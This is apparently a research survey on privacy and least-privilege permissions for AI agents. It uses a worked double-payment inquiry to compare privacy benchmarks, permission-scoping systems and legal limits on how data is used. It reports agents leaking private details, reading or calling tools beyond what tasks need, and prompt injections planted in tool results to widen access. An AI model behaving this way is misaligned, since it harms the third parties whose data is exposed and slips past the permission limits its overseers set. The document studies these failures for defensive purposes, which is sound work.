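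The researchers tested 12 agents, each combining a language model with the software framework that runs it. Language models helped decide which disclosures were inappropriate by checking them against laws such as the GDPR and judging them from the standpoint of three attitudes to privacy. A task counted as a leak if at least one protected detail reached someone who should not have it.

On a single attempt, the leak rate ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. Every agent completed at least 93.8% of the tasks, so the agents that leaked less did not do so by giving up. The framework also affected the leak rate, which rose to 43.6% when Claude Opus 5 ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code.

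These rates are higher than we should expect in ordinary office work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something and worded the instructions to make oversharing tempting. For example, they asked for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The share of tasks with at least one leak was about 4 to 19 percentage points higher over five attempts than over one. For Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, it rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. If every task had carried the same risk and the attempts had been independent, it would have risen to about 86%, so the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks. A company can find many of its risky tasks by testing them beforehand, but one clean attempt doesn't prove that a task is safe.

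Agents protected obviously sensitive details best. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also broke the GDPR's rule on special category data less often than its more general rules. An agent may therefore be less likely to leak the clerk's diagnosis than a remark about a difficult colleague in the same email.

AgentCIScope puts the protected details in documents that the agent would naturally open to do its task, so it cannot measure needless reading. An agent could read everything and still get a perfect score, as long as it passed on nothing it shouldn't.

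### When the search itself gives information away

An agent can also leak information before it writes an answer, because each web search passes information to an outside service. Suppose the manager's agent searches the web for news about the supplier's change of bank, and then for how to recover a duplicate payment of €48,200. The second query doesn't name the supplier, but anyone who sees both can guess whom the company paid twice and how much.

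*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,001 research tasks, 790 of which require both a company's private documents and public web pages. The companies and their documents are fictional. Each task is a chain of questions in which one answer supplies a detail for the next. For example, an agent might first have to find in a private file how much a supermarket's online traffic grew in 2020. The answer is 15%, and the next question is about a public document that contains this figure. The agent is therefore likely to put a private number into a web search.

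A second language model acts as the eavesdropper. It sees all the agent's web queries in order, but none of the private documents or answers. The researchers measure what it can infer at three levels:

- Intent: it can guess the questions that the agent is researching.
- Answers: it can answer specific questions about the private documents.
- Full information: it can state true facts about those documents without first seeing any questions.

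The main leak rate is the share of tasks in which the eavesdropper gets at least one private fact fully or partly right, at either of the last two levels. All six open models tested leaked frequently. Instructing the models to protect privacy had uneven effects. It reduced the rate for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, from 34.0% to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched the web less often, not because it worded its queries more carefully.

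Gurung and colleagues then trained this model in two ways. The first rewarded only success at the task, such as searching in the right place and selecting the document with the answer. The second also penalised queries that revealed private facts.

| Version of the model | Tasks with every answer correct | Tasks with a leak | Web queries per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
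| Training for success only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Training for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training the agent only for success made leaks worse, at least partly because the agent sent more queries, which gave the eavesdropper more information. Developers who reward agents only for finding answers may unintentionally cause the same effect.

For the privacy penalty, the researchers trained another small model to estimate the probability that a set of queries reveals a private fact. The penalty has two parts. The first is the amount by which this probability exceeds 0.5 for the latest batch of queries alone. The second measures how much the latest batch adds to the earlier ones:

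```
direct = max(0, P(latest) − 0.5)
mosaic = max(0, P(earlier and latest) − max(P(earlier), 0.5))
penalty = the larger of the two
```

Suppose the probability is 0.2 for the latest batch of queries alone, 0.4 for the earlier queries, and 0.9 for all of them together. The direct part is zero, but the mosaic part is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent is penalized for queries that look harmless on their own. The same idea could apply to an agent that combines a taxi receipt with initials in a payment log, although the researchers applied it only to web queries.

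After this training, the agent sent more web queries than the original model, but they revealed less. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that included a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. Adding a filter that removed every name from the queries reduced leaks further, to 1.1% of tasks, but the agent then solved only 52.6% of them.

The size of the improvement depends on the eavesdropper. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the eavesdropper on 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 52.0% before privacy-aware training and 14.3% after. The researchers trained only small models, and their eavesdropper saw every query, which a real one might not. Still, the evidence that training can make an agent's queries reveal less is fairly strong, since two other small models showed the same pattern.

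None of this tests whether the agent should have opened the private documents. It needed them to answer the questions, and the leak came from what it did after opening them.

### Training for contextual norms

*It Takes Two* (2026) describes SelfCI, a training method that aims to teach a model which details are appropriate to disclose in a given situation, following the theory of contextual integrity. The training examples are invented tasks in which each detail is labelled as one the model may or may not disclose. The model first writes reasons for these labels. Two copies of it then serve as teachers, one given the reasons for including the necessary details and the other given the reasons for leaving out the rest. Training moves the model towards responses to which both teachers assign a high probability.

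With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of responses that contained all the necessary details and none of the inappropriate ones rose from 23.3% to 53.4%. The method also transferred reasonably well to a separate test of agents' final actions, where the leak rate fell for six of the seven models in the study, including from 46.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

This is useful when the manager's agent writes its answer, which should mention the two invoices and omit the diagnosis. But the training examples come with agreed labels, which a real workplace rarely has. The researchers also evaluated only final responses, so a model could score well and still read the clerk's entire mailbox. They left leaks through tool calls and stored notes to future work.

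### Reading more than the task needs

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured needless reading itself in *PrivacyPeek*. They wrote 1,182 cases in areas such as healthcare and finance, and fixed the minimum information each task required before testing any model. An item belonged to this minimum only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. In one case, an agent that needs two laboratory values can request either those two fields or the whole patient record, which also contains a home address and a national identity number.

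All ten agents sometimes read sensitive information that the task didn't require. The weakest model did so in 6.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52.0%. Agents that completed more tasks generally did this more often, although GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of tasks and overstepped in only 20.6%. An explicit privacy instruction reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 48.2% to 36.5%. These models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which AgentCIScope covered, so the rates may not hold for newer agents.

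*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that the precision of the request matters most. The seven models tested chose from six tools in each of eight areas, including banking and email. They called almost exactly the tools required when the request was precise, but 2.7 times as many when it was vague. Human reviewers judged 71.2% of a sample of the extra calls unwanted, though they were more tolerant when the request had been vague.

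The researchers have a simple explanation for this. Let θ be the probability that the agent needs a tool, c⁻ the loss from leaving out a tool it needs, and c⁺ the loss from calling one it doesn't. Calling the tool is worthwhile if θc⁻ is greater than (1 − θ)c⁺, that is, if θ exceeds c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻). If missing a needed tool is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. In the worked example, the threshold for opening the mailbox was 37.5%. An agent trained mainly to be helpful may use a much lower threshold, because its c⁺ leaves out the clerk's loss of privacy.

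Several of the limits suggested for the manager's agent depend on written reasons, but in *OverAct*, models that had to justify each planned call would have accessed 9% more unnecessary personal data. They would have accessed 36% less when they instead had to remove unjustified calls from their plan, and 43% less when they had to do both, although they then also left out slightly more of the tools they needed. This is further evidence that reasons protect the clerk only if somebody can reject them.

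### Searches without a known scope

In *PrivacyPeek* and *OverAct*, someone could write down the correct scope before the agent started. Scoring an open-ended search the same way would be unfair, because searching the shared folder would count as unnecessary whenever the explanation turned out to be in the mailbox.

The worked example suggests a fairer test. Researchers could run the same search many times, placing the explanation in each source as often as the example assumes. Unless the log or the folder contains clues that would allow a better search, they should see a sign of poor judgement only if the average privacy loss is above 8.3, the figure for the best fixed order.

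*Read and Ignore* (2026) comes closer to open-ended search. It examines what agents read in simulated public services, both when they have an explicit task and when they decide for themselves what to do. Without an explicit task, agents read the service's records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or chose a task of their own in only 18.7%. When they had to write a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%. These figures measure how often agents read the records, but not how much of that material they needed.

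The second result shows that an agent can also read too little. If the manager's agent blames the clerk for the double payment without opening the log, leaving the log unread does not usefully protect anyone's privacy. A test of judgement should penalise reading too little as well as too much.

A realistic test would also have to follow the agent from one kind of source to another. Every benchmark in Lahjouji and Colaco's June 2026 survey covers only one part of an agent's surroundings, such as its tools or its memory. But the manager's agent might go from a database to a folder to a mailbox, and keep notes for the next payment inquiry.

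For agents in real use, *PrivacyPeek* recommends that the person responsible for a process set the scope together with a privacy reviewer or another expert, and that a person decide any unclear cases. In the clerk's mailbox, though, a large share of the messages would be unclear until somebody opened them.

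## Can access be derived from the task and widened as the search goes on?

A company can derive a reasonable starting set of permissions from the text of a task, but an open-ended search often needs something the text does not mention. The company then has to widen the agent's access mid-search. The methods researchers have tested are fairly good at stopping an attacker who wants the agent to send money or leak a file. They do much less for the clerk, because some of them let the agent read without any check.

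### From the manager's question to a set of credentials

Task-derived permissions are permissions that a system computes from the text of a task when somebody assigns it. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes a design that works as follows:

1. The manager types her request. A separate program, which the agent cannot influence, receives the request and a list of all available permissions.
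2. The program estimates how likely the task is to require each permission and selects those above a threshold. Riskier permissions have a higher threshold.
3. The system removes any permission that the manager's department may not hold. It also breaks up forbidden combinations, such as reading the company database and sending email to outsiders.
4. The system issues credentials for the remaining permissions and withholds the rest.

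Nobody can misuse a credential that the agent never receives, however clever the attack.

Noyan built a dataset of 600 tasks for an invented software company with six departments and 15 permissions. A language model wrote the tasks without being given the list of permissions, and a separate call labelled each task with the fewest permissions it required. A reviewer independently relabelled 60 of the tasks and agreed with the model on about 97% of the individual decisions.

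The tasks also exposed mistakes in the limits for each department. Noyan had based these limits on the company's written policy, but 46 tasks needed a permission outside them, and most of those were tasks the department would plausibly do. The finance department, for instance, needed the issue tracker. After Noyan revised the policy and the limits and regenerated the tasks, only three such cases remained. A company that writes access lists from job descriptions will probably make similar mistakes.

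*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tested three programs on 100 of these tasks, after using the other 500 for training and examples.

| Program | Tasks with an excess permission | Tasks missing a required permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-frequency baseline | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on the dataset | 23% | 21% |
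| Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for using such a program to block access in a real company. The program had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they required, and the share of its grants that were correct, averaged across permissions, had to be at least 90%. No program met both conditions at any threshold.

The design still removes a lot of needless access. It withheld 84.4% of the full set of 15 permissions, weighted by risk, while the department limits alone withheld 27.9%. These figures include permissions that the system wrongly withheld.

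Most of the remaining errors were bad for people in the clerk's position. At the recommended thresholds, three read permissions (for the database, email and the internal knowledge base) made up 58% of the excess grants, and each covers a whole source. Noyan suggests splitting the database permission by data sensitivity, and a company could do the same for email.

The rules against combinations made no measurable difference when the trained program worked. When Noyan bypassed it and applied the rules to the department limits alone, they blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair, but the department held both. Noyan therefore recommends enforcing these rules while the agent works, when the system can check which permissions the agent uses.

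### Four other designs

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy for each request. The model receives the request and any information the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names, but no message text. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, limits on the inputs and a human-readable reason. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the example policy lets the agent send email only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and does not let it delete anything.

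*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rules but revises them during the task. A language model drafts a policy from the request and proposes changes as tool results come in. A solver, which is a program that settles logical formulas, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows no tool calls that the current one forbids, the system applies it immediately. Otherwise the change widens the agent's access and needs approval. An attacker who fools the language model therefore cannot widen access unnoticed.

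*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds on OAuth, the standard that lets an application act on a user's account at another service. The system takes the agent's plan, computes the lowest-weight set of OAuth permissions that covers it, and asks the user to approve that set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is only one such set. If the clerk and a supervisor both have the same email, access to either mailbox would be enough, and neither set of permissions contains the other. The choice then depends on the weights somebody has assigned to the two mailboxes.

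An OAuth permission usually covers a type of action, such as transferring money, without fixing the amount or the recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, in which each service receives the user's signed request and derives from it which call to expect. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance from her bank account, and the card company supplies a signed balance of $1,200. The bank accepts a payment of $300 but asks her about one of $301. One drawback is that PAuth reveals the user's request to every service. In the double-payment case, an outside mail provider would learn that the company was investigating a payment.

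### When the search turns up a new lead

Suppose the agent finds the note "as agreed by email" on the second invoice, but has no permission to open the clerk's mailbox. The five designs would respond roughly as follows:

| Design | Response to the new lead |
| --- | --- |
| Noyan's program | The mailbox stays closed, because the program considers only the original request |
| Conseca | The system refuses and gives a reason, and the agent can ask the user |
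| Progent | The language model proposes a wider policy, which needs approval |
| MiniScope | The plan has changed, so the user has to approve a new set of permissions |
| PAuth | The mail service cannot derive the call from the request, so it asks the user |

In each case, either the agent fails or somebody has to make a new decision. Noyan acknowledges this problem with the example of an agent investigating a software failure. The agent may seem to need only the error report, then discover that it has to read the code, and then run it. A system that sets permissions from the first request alone must either withhold these permissions and break the task, or grant nearly everything the department may hold.

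The thresholds have the same effect in the worked example. At Noyan's recommended settings, the program must be 80% confident to grant a high-risk permission, 60% for a medium-risk one and 40% for a low-risk one. The mailbox starts with a 30% chance of holding the explanation, so a well-calibrated program would withhold access to it whatever its risk level. That decision is right at the start but becomes wrong once searches of the log and the folder have failed, and by then the program has finished its work.

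The dataset cannot measure this kind of error because it has one smallest set of permissions for each task, while the double payment has several possible sets, depending on where the explanation is. Still, the text of the task is a much better guide to what the agent may do than to what it must read. To answer the manager's question, the agent does not need to change records, pay anyone or write to outsiders, so the company can withhold those permissions from the start.

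A system that updates permissions from what the agent finds also lets attackers try to widen the agent's access. A dishonest supplier could add a note to the invoice that sends the agent into the mailbox unnecessarily. Shi and colleagues point out that legitimate and malicious requests for more access arrive in the same tool results. Conseca avoids this danger by keeping such text away from the model that writes the policy, but Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that it therefore cannot predict well which actions a task will require when they depend on data the agent hasn't yet read. Their example is a request to do whatever the manager's email asks.

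An allowed call can also return something that no existing permission covers. For example, a search of the shared folder might return a link to an archived mailbox. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats admitting the new resource as a separate decision, made after the call. This fits need-to-know well, for the same reason that intelligence agencies separate discovering a report from reading it.

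What an agent needed is easier to test after the task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays a task with one action removed and classifies the action as unnecessary if the agent still achieves the user's goal. The method found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. But a replay, like other tests made in hindsight, would probably count a sensible but fruitless look at the payment log as unnecessary.

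### Asking the user each time

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal access and requesting more when the agent needs it. The user usually has to approve each request.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve almost all permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that they accepted 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

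Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates do not prove that users are careless. An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but the decline within a session fits the usual explanation, approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts when they see too many.

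The same article reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. As a partial remedy, the manager's company could therefore ask for one decision on a stage of the search, such as "read the four messages that contain the disputed invoice number", instead of one for each message. A plan for the whole search would be less useful, because nobody can write its later stages yet.

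The person who approves a request also needs reliable information. Parkinson and colleagues, in their paper on elastic least privilege, recommend building the explanation from facts the system itself has recorded, such as the task and the permissions the agent already holds, because an attacker may control what the agent writes about its own request. The clerk's representative, not the finance manager, should approve access to the clerk's mailbox.

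### Widening without a person

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. It rejected 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. But Anthropic explains that the classifier doesn't check file reads or searches within files, because they change nothing. This is reasonable for protecting a programmer's own project. If a company copied the arrangement and stored the clerk's messages as files, the agent could read them without the classifier checking.

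The classifier also receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something, and removes the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. In a search, this also removes the best evidence for granting access. The reason to open the mailbox is the note on the invoice, which is a tool result. A company could have the classifier check the invoice for a reference to an email, but a dishonest supplier could then influence the classifier's decision.

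Another option is to let the agent widen its access freely inside a fixed outer bound. With Progent, an organisation can set permanent rules that no policy for a single task can override, and it can approve some kinds of widening automatically. The finance manager's company could forbid personnel files outright, let the agent open any supplier invoice, and require a person's approval for mailboxes. The bound protects everything outside it, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer the payment log to a folder of employees' expense claims if both are inside.

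### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed to supply such a reason by putting a price on extra access. Their design has five main parts:

- The baseline is the access that the agent always has, free of charge.
- The envelope is the most access that the owner allows it to acquire without a change of policy.
- The ceiling is a set of combinations that the agent may never hold, whatever it pays.
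- A lease is a temporary grant of extra access, which ends automatically.
- The budget pays for leases and refills over time.

Every permission has a weight: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. In their example, the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so an agent can hold a permission to read for an hour, one to write for 20 minutes and one to administer for just under seven. The price also rises as the agent approaches the ceiling:

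```
multiplier      = 1 / (1 − proximity to the ceiling)
cost per minute = multiplier × total weight of the leased permissions
```

The ceiling in their example forbids an agent from combining three things in one session: text from outsiders, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. Proximity is the share of these three that the session already has. In the double-payment case, suppose the payment log is the baseline and has none of the three. The folder contains invoices written by outsiders, and the mailbox contains outsiders' text and sensitive data.

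| What the agent holds | Proximity | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Log and folder | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Log, folder and mailbox | 2/3 | 3 | 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 |
| All of these and email to outsiders | 1 | Infinite | Refused |

Adding the mailbox doubles what the folder adds to the agent's total, from 1.5 to 3. The agent can reduce its total to 3 by giving the folder back. Giving up the mailbox as well would not let it email outsiders, because the session is still treated as exposed to sensitive data.

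The proposal's budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. Requests made in quick succession use extra units, and this extra amount halves every 30 minutes. If the budget runs out, the system withdraws all leased permissions. If a request is inside the envelope but needs more units than the agent has left, it goes to the owner.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the effect with a coding agent repairing a program. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units per minute, then holds permission to read and write for six minutes at 14 units per minute, which includes the surcharge, for a total of 9 + 84 = 93 units. If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 12 × 20 = 240 units. In a second example, a planted instruction makes an agent request access to one private code repository after another. The agent gets access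 to eight before its budget runs out, and the ceiling prevents it from publishing any of them.

These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters the researchers chose to show how the model behaves. They have not run an experiment, and they say their central open question is whether agents would respond to prices. An agent has no built-in reason to save its budget, and the earlier tests of cost labels on tools suggest that showing it a price is rarely enough to make it do so.

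### What the prices leave out

The larger problem for need-to-know is that the weights measure what an operation can change, so reading a diagnosis has the same weight of 1 as reading a price list. Confidentiality matters only through the ceiling, because sensitive data brings the session closer to a forbidden combination. Once the session is treated as sensitive, reading the clerk's email about sick leave counts no more than reading the one about a delivery date.

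The agent also uses up its budget according to how long it holds a permission, not how much it reads. If it has given back the folder, holding the mailbox uses 3 units per minute before any surcharge, and the budget refills at 5, so it never falls. An agent that reads all 600 messages in one minute uses 3 units, while one that reads four messages but keeps its access for ten minutes uses 30. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds. They recommend that the ceiling exclude any permission whose misuse is irreversible, or that a person approve each use. The clerk's mailbox seems to be such a permission.

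The proposal also includes a slower adjustment, in which the system suggests that the owner add a permission to the baseline if an agent has leased it in enough of its recent tasks. Parkinson and colleagues stress that frequent use does not show that permanent access is safe. Payment inquiries may well lead to the clerk's mailbox often, but the company should be prepared to reject the suggestion every time.

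The company could correct some of this itself by changing the weights, because the guarantees about the ceiling and the budget hold for any positive weights. It might use the privacy costs from the worked example, such as 15 for the mailbox, which would limit a mailbox lease to four minutes. An agent can read a lot in four minutes, so the company would also need to count each message against the budget.

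### Risk tokens

Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea of an access budget to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. JASON proposed that intelligence staff spend risk tokens to get access. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document, on screen only, for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, giving staff a reason to choose less risky ways to work. The agency might renew the tokens once a year, and anyone whose risk rose too far would need a manager's approval.

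JASON's older idea is better for the clerk in one respect, because it priced access to a document according to its risk, so an agent would pay more for a diagnosis than for a delivery date. But it has the same weakness as document labels, since somebody has to assess every message first.

Later researchers gave users budgets that expired at the end of each period, but worried that people would use up what was left to avoid losing it. Parkinson and colleagues avoid this with a budget that refills continuously. They also note that earlier schemes relied partly on people's fear of an audit. An agent has no such fear, so the system has to enforce the limit.

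### How to compare such systems

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, propose several criteria for judging permission systems: how many attacks they prevent, how often they refuse legitimate actions, how much they demand of the user and how much delay they cause. They add whether a system works with existing identity systems and preserves an audit trail. The published results cover some of these:

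| System | Attacks or overreach | Effect on legitimate work | Demands on the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change in tasks completed | 6% of policy changes needed approval |
| Conseca | Refused to forward security emails except when the task called for it | Completed 12.0 of 20 tasks on average, against 14.0 without a policy | None, unless the developer asks the user to approve policies |
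| PAuth | Stopped all 634 altered calls | Accepted all 100 legitimate tasks | One question for each unexpected call |
| Claude Code's classifier | Missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach | Blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls | The user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems. Progent's 1.0% came from a run that approved every widening automatically, and human review reduced it to 0%. The same test allowed read-only tools that the researchers considered non-sensitive, so the 6% leaves out many of the requests a search would produce. PAuth's perfect score depends on tasks whose text determines the right calls. If a call depends on something the agent reads in a file, PAuth has to ask the user.

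There is less evidence on delay. Noyan cites published benchmarks that suggest a small model like RoBERTa-large takes between tens and several hundred milliseconds, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 takes 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to begin its answer. Neither delay would matter much to the finance manager, but waiting for somebody to approve a request could easily take longer than the rest of the search.

False refusals are also harder to recognise in an open-ended search, because the evaluator has to judge each one by what the agent had found when it asked for access.

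None of these criteria measures what an agent needlessly learns about other people. Shi and colleagues, for example, assume that the user is benign and that the danger comes from outsiders. Surapani and colleagues identify a related gap, though, which is the lack of limits on the combined effect of many separately permitted calls. In the worked example, a system that opened all three sources every time would never refuse a legitimate request or bother the manager with a question, so a company should also measure privacy loss.

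## Can limits on use replace limits on reading?

Limits on use cannot fully replace limits on reading, but a strict use limit lets a company be less exact about which messages its agent may open. Suppose the company has narrowed the clerk's mailbox to 35 messages that mention the supplier. A separate program could read all 35 and report only what explains the double payment. The company would have a much weaker case for letting that program read the whole mailbox at the start of every inquiry.

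A use limit is a rule on what someone may do with information after reading it. The argument for use limits is that if an agent must read an email to judge its relevance, the company should let it read widely and restrict what it keeps, combines and passes on. Landau (2015) gives a more general reason for the growing interest in controlling use. Older privacy rules relied on telling people about data collection and asking for their consent, and neither works well when organisations collect data in many small amounts and people face too many complex decisions. Consent is also impractical for the people who write to the clerk, since nobody could realistically ask them about each email.

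### Police searches of computers

American criminal law has a well-developed version of this argument. Police with a warrant for digital evidence normally take every computer they find, then search the contents for the files the warrant describes. Kerr (2015), in *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence*, accepts that they may look through everything, because they can't otherwise be sure of finding all the evidence. But he would bar them from using any data the warrant doesn't describe ("nonresponsive data"). In his view, taking the whole computer is reasonable only as a step towards carrying out the warrant, and that justification ends once the police use the other files. He allows an exception for emergencies that the files reveal.

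Such a rule has to define "use". Simple Justice's *Seize It All And Let God Sort It Out Later* (2015), a post on a legal blog, raises the question of whether Kerr would only keep the data out of court or also stop investigators from following it up. Kerr's article rules out using the data to get another warrant. The finance manager's company would need a similarly broad rule, because an agent that found an email about a gift from another supplier could leave the gift out of its answer and still go on to search that supplier's invoices.

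Oregon's Supreme Court adopted a version of Kerr's rule in *State v. Mansor* in 2018. Police investigating a baby's death had a warrant for the father's internet searches on one day, but the examiners reported on years of his online activity. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, the court accepted that such broad searches are lawful, but held that the state should not use information the warrant did not authorise it to look for. The father's conviction did not stand, so a use limit can have serious consequences for a prosecution.

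A limit on use can also hurt the person it protects. Folberg (2020) points out in *Search Warrants for Digital Speech* that American prosecutors have a duty to search for evidence that helps the defence, and that limits on searching or on use conflict with this duty. If an unrelated email showed that the clerk had warned a manager about duplicate invoices, the clerk would want the company to use it. The clerk's representative should therefore be able to release such an item.

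Kerr's proposal also starts from a warrant, so a judge has already found good reason to expect evidence on the computer. The finance manager has no such approval. Kerr's earlier article, *Ex Ante Regulation of Computer Search and Seizure*, argued that judges should not set additional rules in advance for how police examine a computer, because courts would then check whether the police had followed those rules instead of working out what makes a search reasonable. *Massive Hard Drives, General Warrants, and the Power of Magistrate Judges* disputes this. Kerr's argument depends on courts reviewing many searches afterwards, but few employees will take an agent's search to court.

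Some American courts do limit what investigators may read. Michigan News Source reports that Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in July 2025 that a warrant to search a phone must specify types of data and time frames.

### Filter teams

Another way to limit use is to have one group of people read the data and another group use it. In 2004 federal investigators obtained a warrant for the drug test results of ten baseball players. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc* (2010), the warrant required trained computer staff, not the investigators on the case, to sort the data first and return anything outside its scope. But a computer specialist copied a directory with the results of hundreds of players and gave it to an investigator, who used what he found to get more warrants. The government admitted it had planned to see whether the directory contained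 anything beyond what the warrant authorised. The court upheld orders to return the data.

Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, joined by four colleagues, added nonbinding guidance for future cases. Filter staff should give investigators only the material the warrant covers, and the government should give up any claim to other evidence it happens to see while sorting. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit En Banc Panel Affirms Fourth Amendment Principles* (2010) explains that the court had removed explicit restrictions on warrants that it adopted earlier. Judge Consuelo Callahan objected to the guidance partly because of the cost of keeping separate staff. That cost matters less for a company using agents, because a second program is cheap.

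Judge Carlos Bea pointed out that the investigator could have copied the ten players' rows into a blank spreadsheet and read their results without seeing anyone else's. The company could do the same with its payment log. An email has no rows to select, so a filter is more useful for email.

### A separate reader

A company can build a filter team from software. A second language model, the reader, opens the messages but has no tools and no way to contact the manager. The main agent receives only the reader's answers, in a fixed format. For each message, the reader might return:

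- whether the message helps to explain the double payment (yes, no or unclear)
- any invoice numbers that also appear in the payment log
- a cause from a short list, such as "entered twice", "corrected invoice" or "handover between colleagues".

Ordinary software rejects anything else and deletes the reader's context after each message. For the clerk's email about sick leave, the agent would receive a yes, an invoice number and "handover between colleagues", but no diagnosis. The reader can work late in the search, when the agent knows which invoice matters, unlike a minimiser that selects data before the search starts.

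The fixed format protects the clerk only if the company also fixes the questions. An agent that could choose its own yes-or-no questions might ask whether a message mentions an illness, and then whether the illness is cancer. Ten such questions can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. If a message gives an unexpected explanation that the fixed questions don't cover, the reader should return "unclear", and the agent can then request the message from someone who can refuse.

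### Labels that follow the data

Labels can control information after the main agent has read it. In information-flow control, which Lahjouji and Colaco recommend, a policy limits where labelled data may go. "Sticky policies" attach conditions of use that travel with the data to other organisations. In the double-payment case, the log might be labelled "accounts" and the clerk's email "health". Anything the agent writes from both would carry both labels, and software would stop text with the health label from reaching the manager.

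But after the agent has read the clerk's email, a cautious system has to put the health label on everything the agent writes, including "two people processed one invoice". The system will then block that answer unless somebody removes the label. A separate reader makes this easier, because the company can decide beforehand that the reader's fixed answers do not need the label.

Labels can also miss what an agent infers. The taxi receipt from the cancer clinic and the initials in the payment log would both be labeled "accounts", and so would the agent's conclusion that the clerk has cancer. The system would catch this only if someone had already written a rule that treats the combination as health information.

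### Rewriting what leaves the agent

Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, describe software that checks each tool call just before it leaves the agent. In their example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the name and address of a cancer hospital, although the city would be enough. The software finds the sensitive items and uses the tool's specification to decide which ones the tool needs. It removes the rest, replaces them or makes them less precise. To measure the improvement, it calculates a privacy cost for each item and adds them up:

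```
privacy cost = sensitivity × exposure × unnecessary (1 if so, 0 if not)
```

Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 4. Exposure ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data protection contract. In the example, the hospital's name counts for 4 and the street address and postcode for 3 each, so the call scores 10. The score falls to zero when the software replaces all three with "New York, NY".

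Across 20 everyday tasks, three older models included unnecessary private details in 81% to 88% of their tool calls. Even when instructed not to, they did so in 36% to 76% of calls. On 307 calls by live models, software that rewrote the calls reduced the privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0%. In a smaller test that ran the rewritten calls, 16 of 20 tasks gave an equivalent result. In the other four, all map requests, the software had removed a necessary address.

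These reductions count only the details the software detected, and its standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers. That version also treats the body of an email as necessary, so it would leave the clerk's diagnosis in a message to the manager. An optional version, which has a language model judge each detail in the text, raised the reduction to between 85.1% and 95.6% but adds about 0.8 seconds per call.

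### Agents that break a stated use limit

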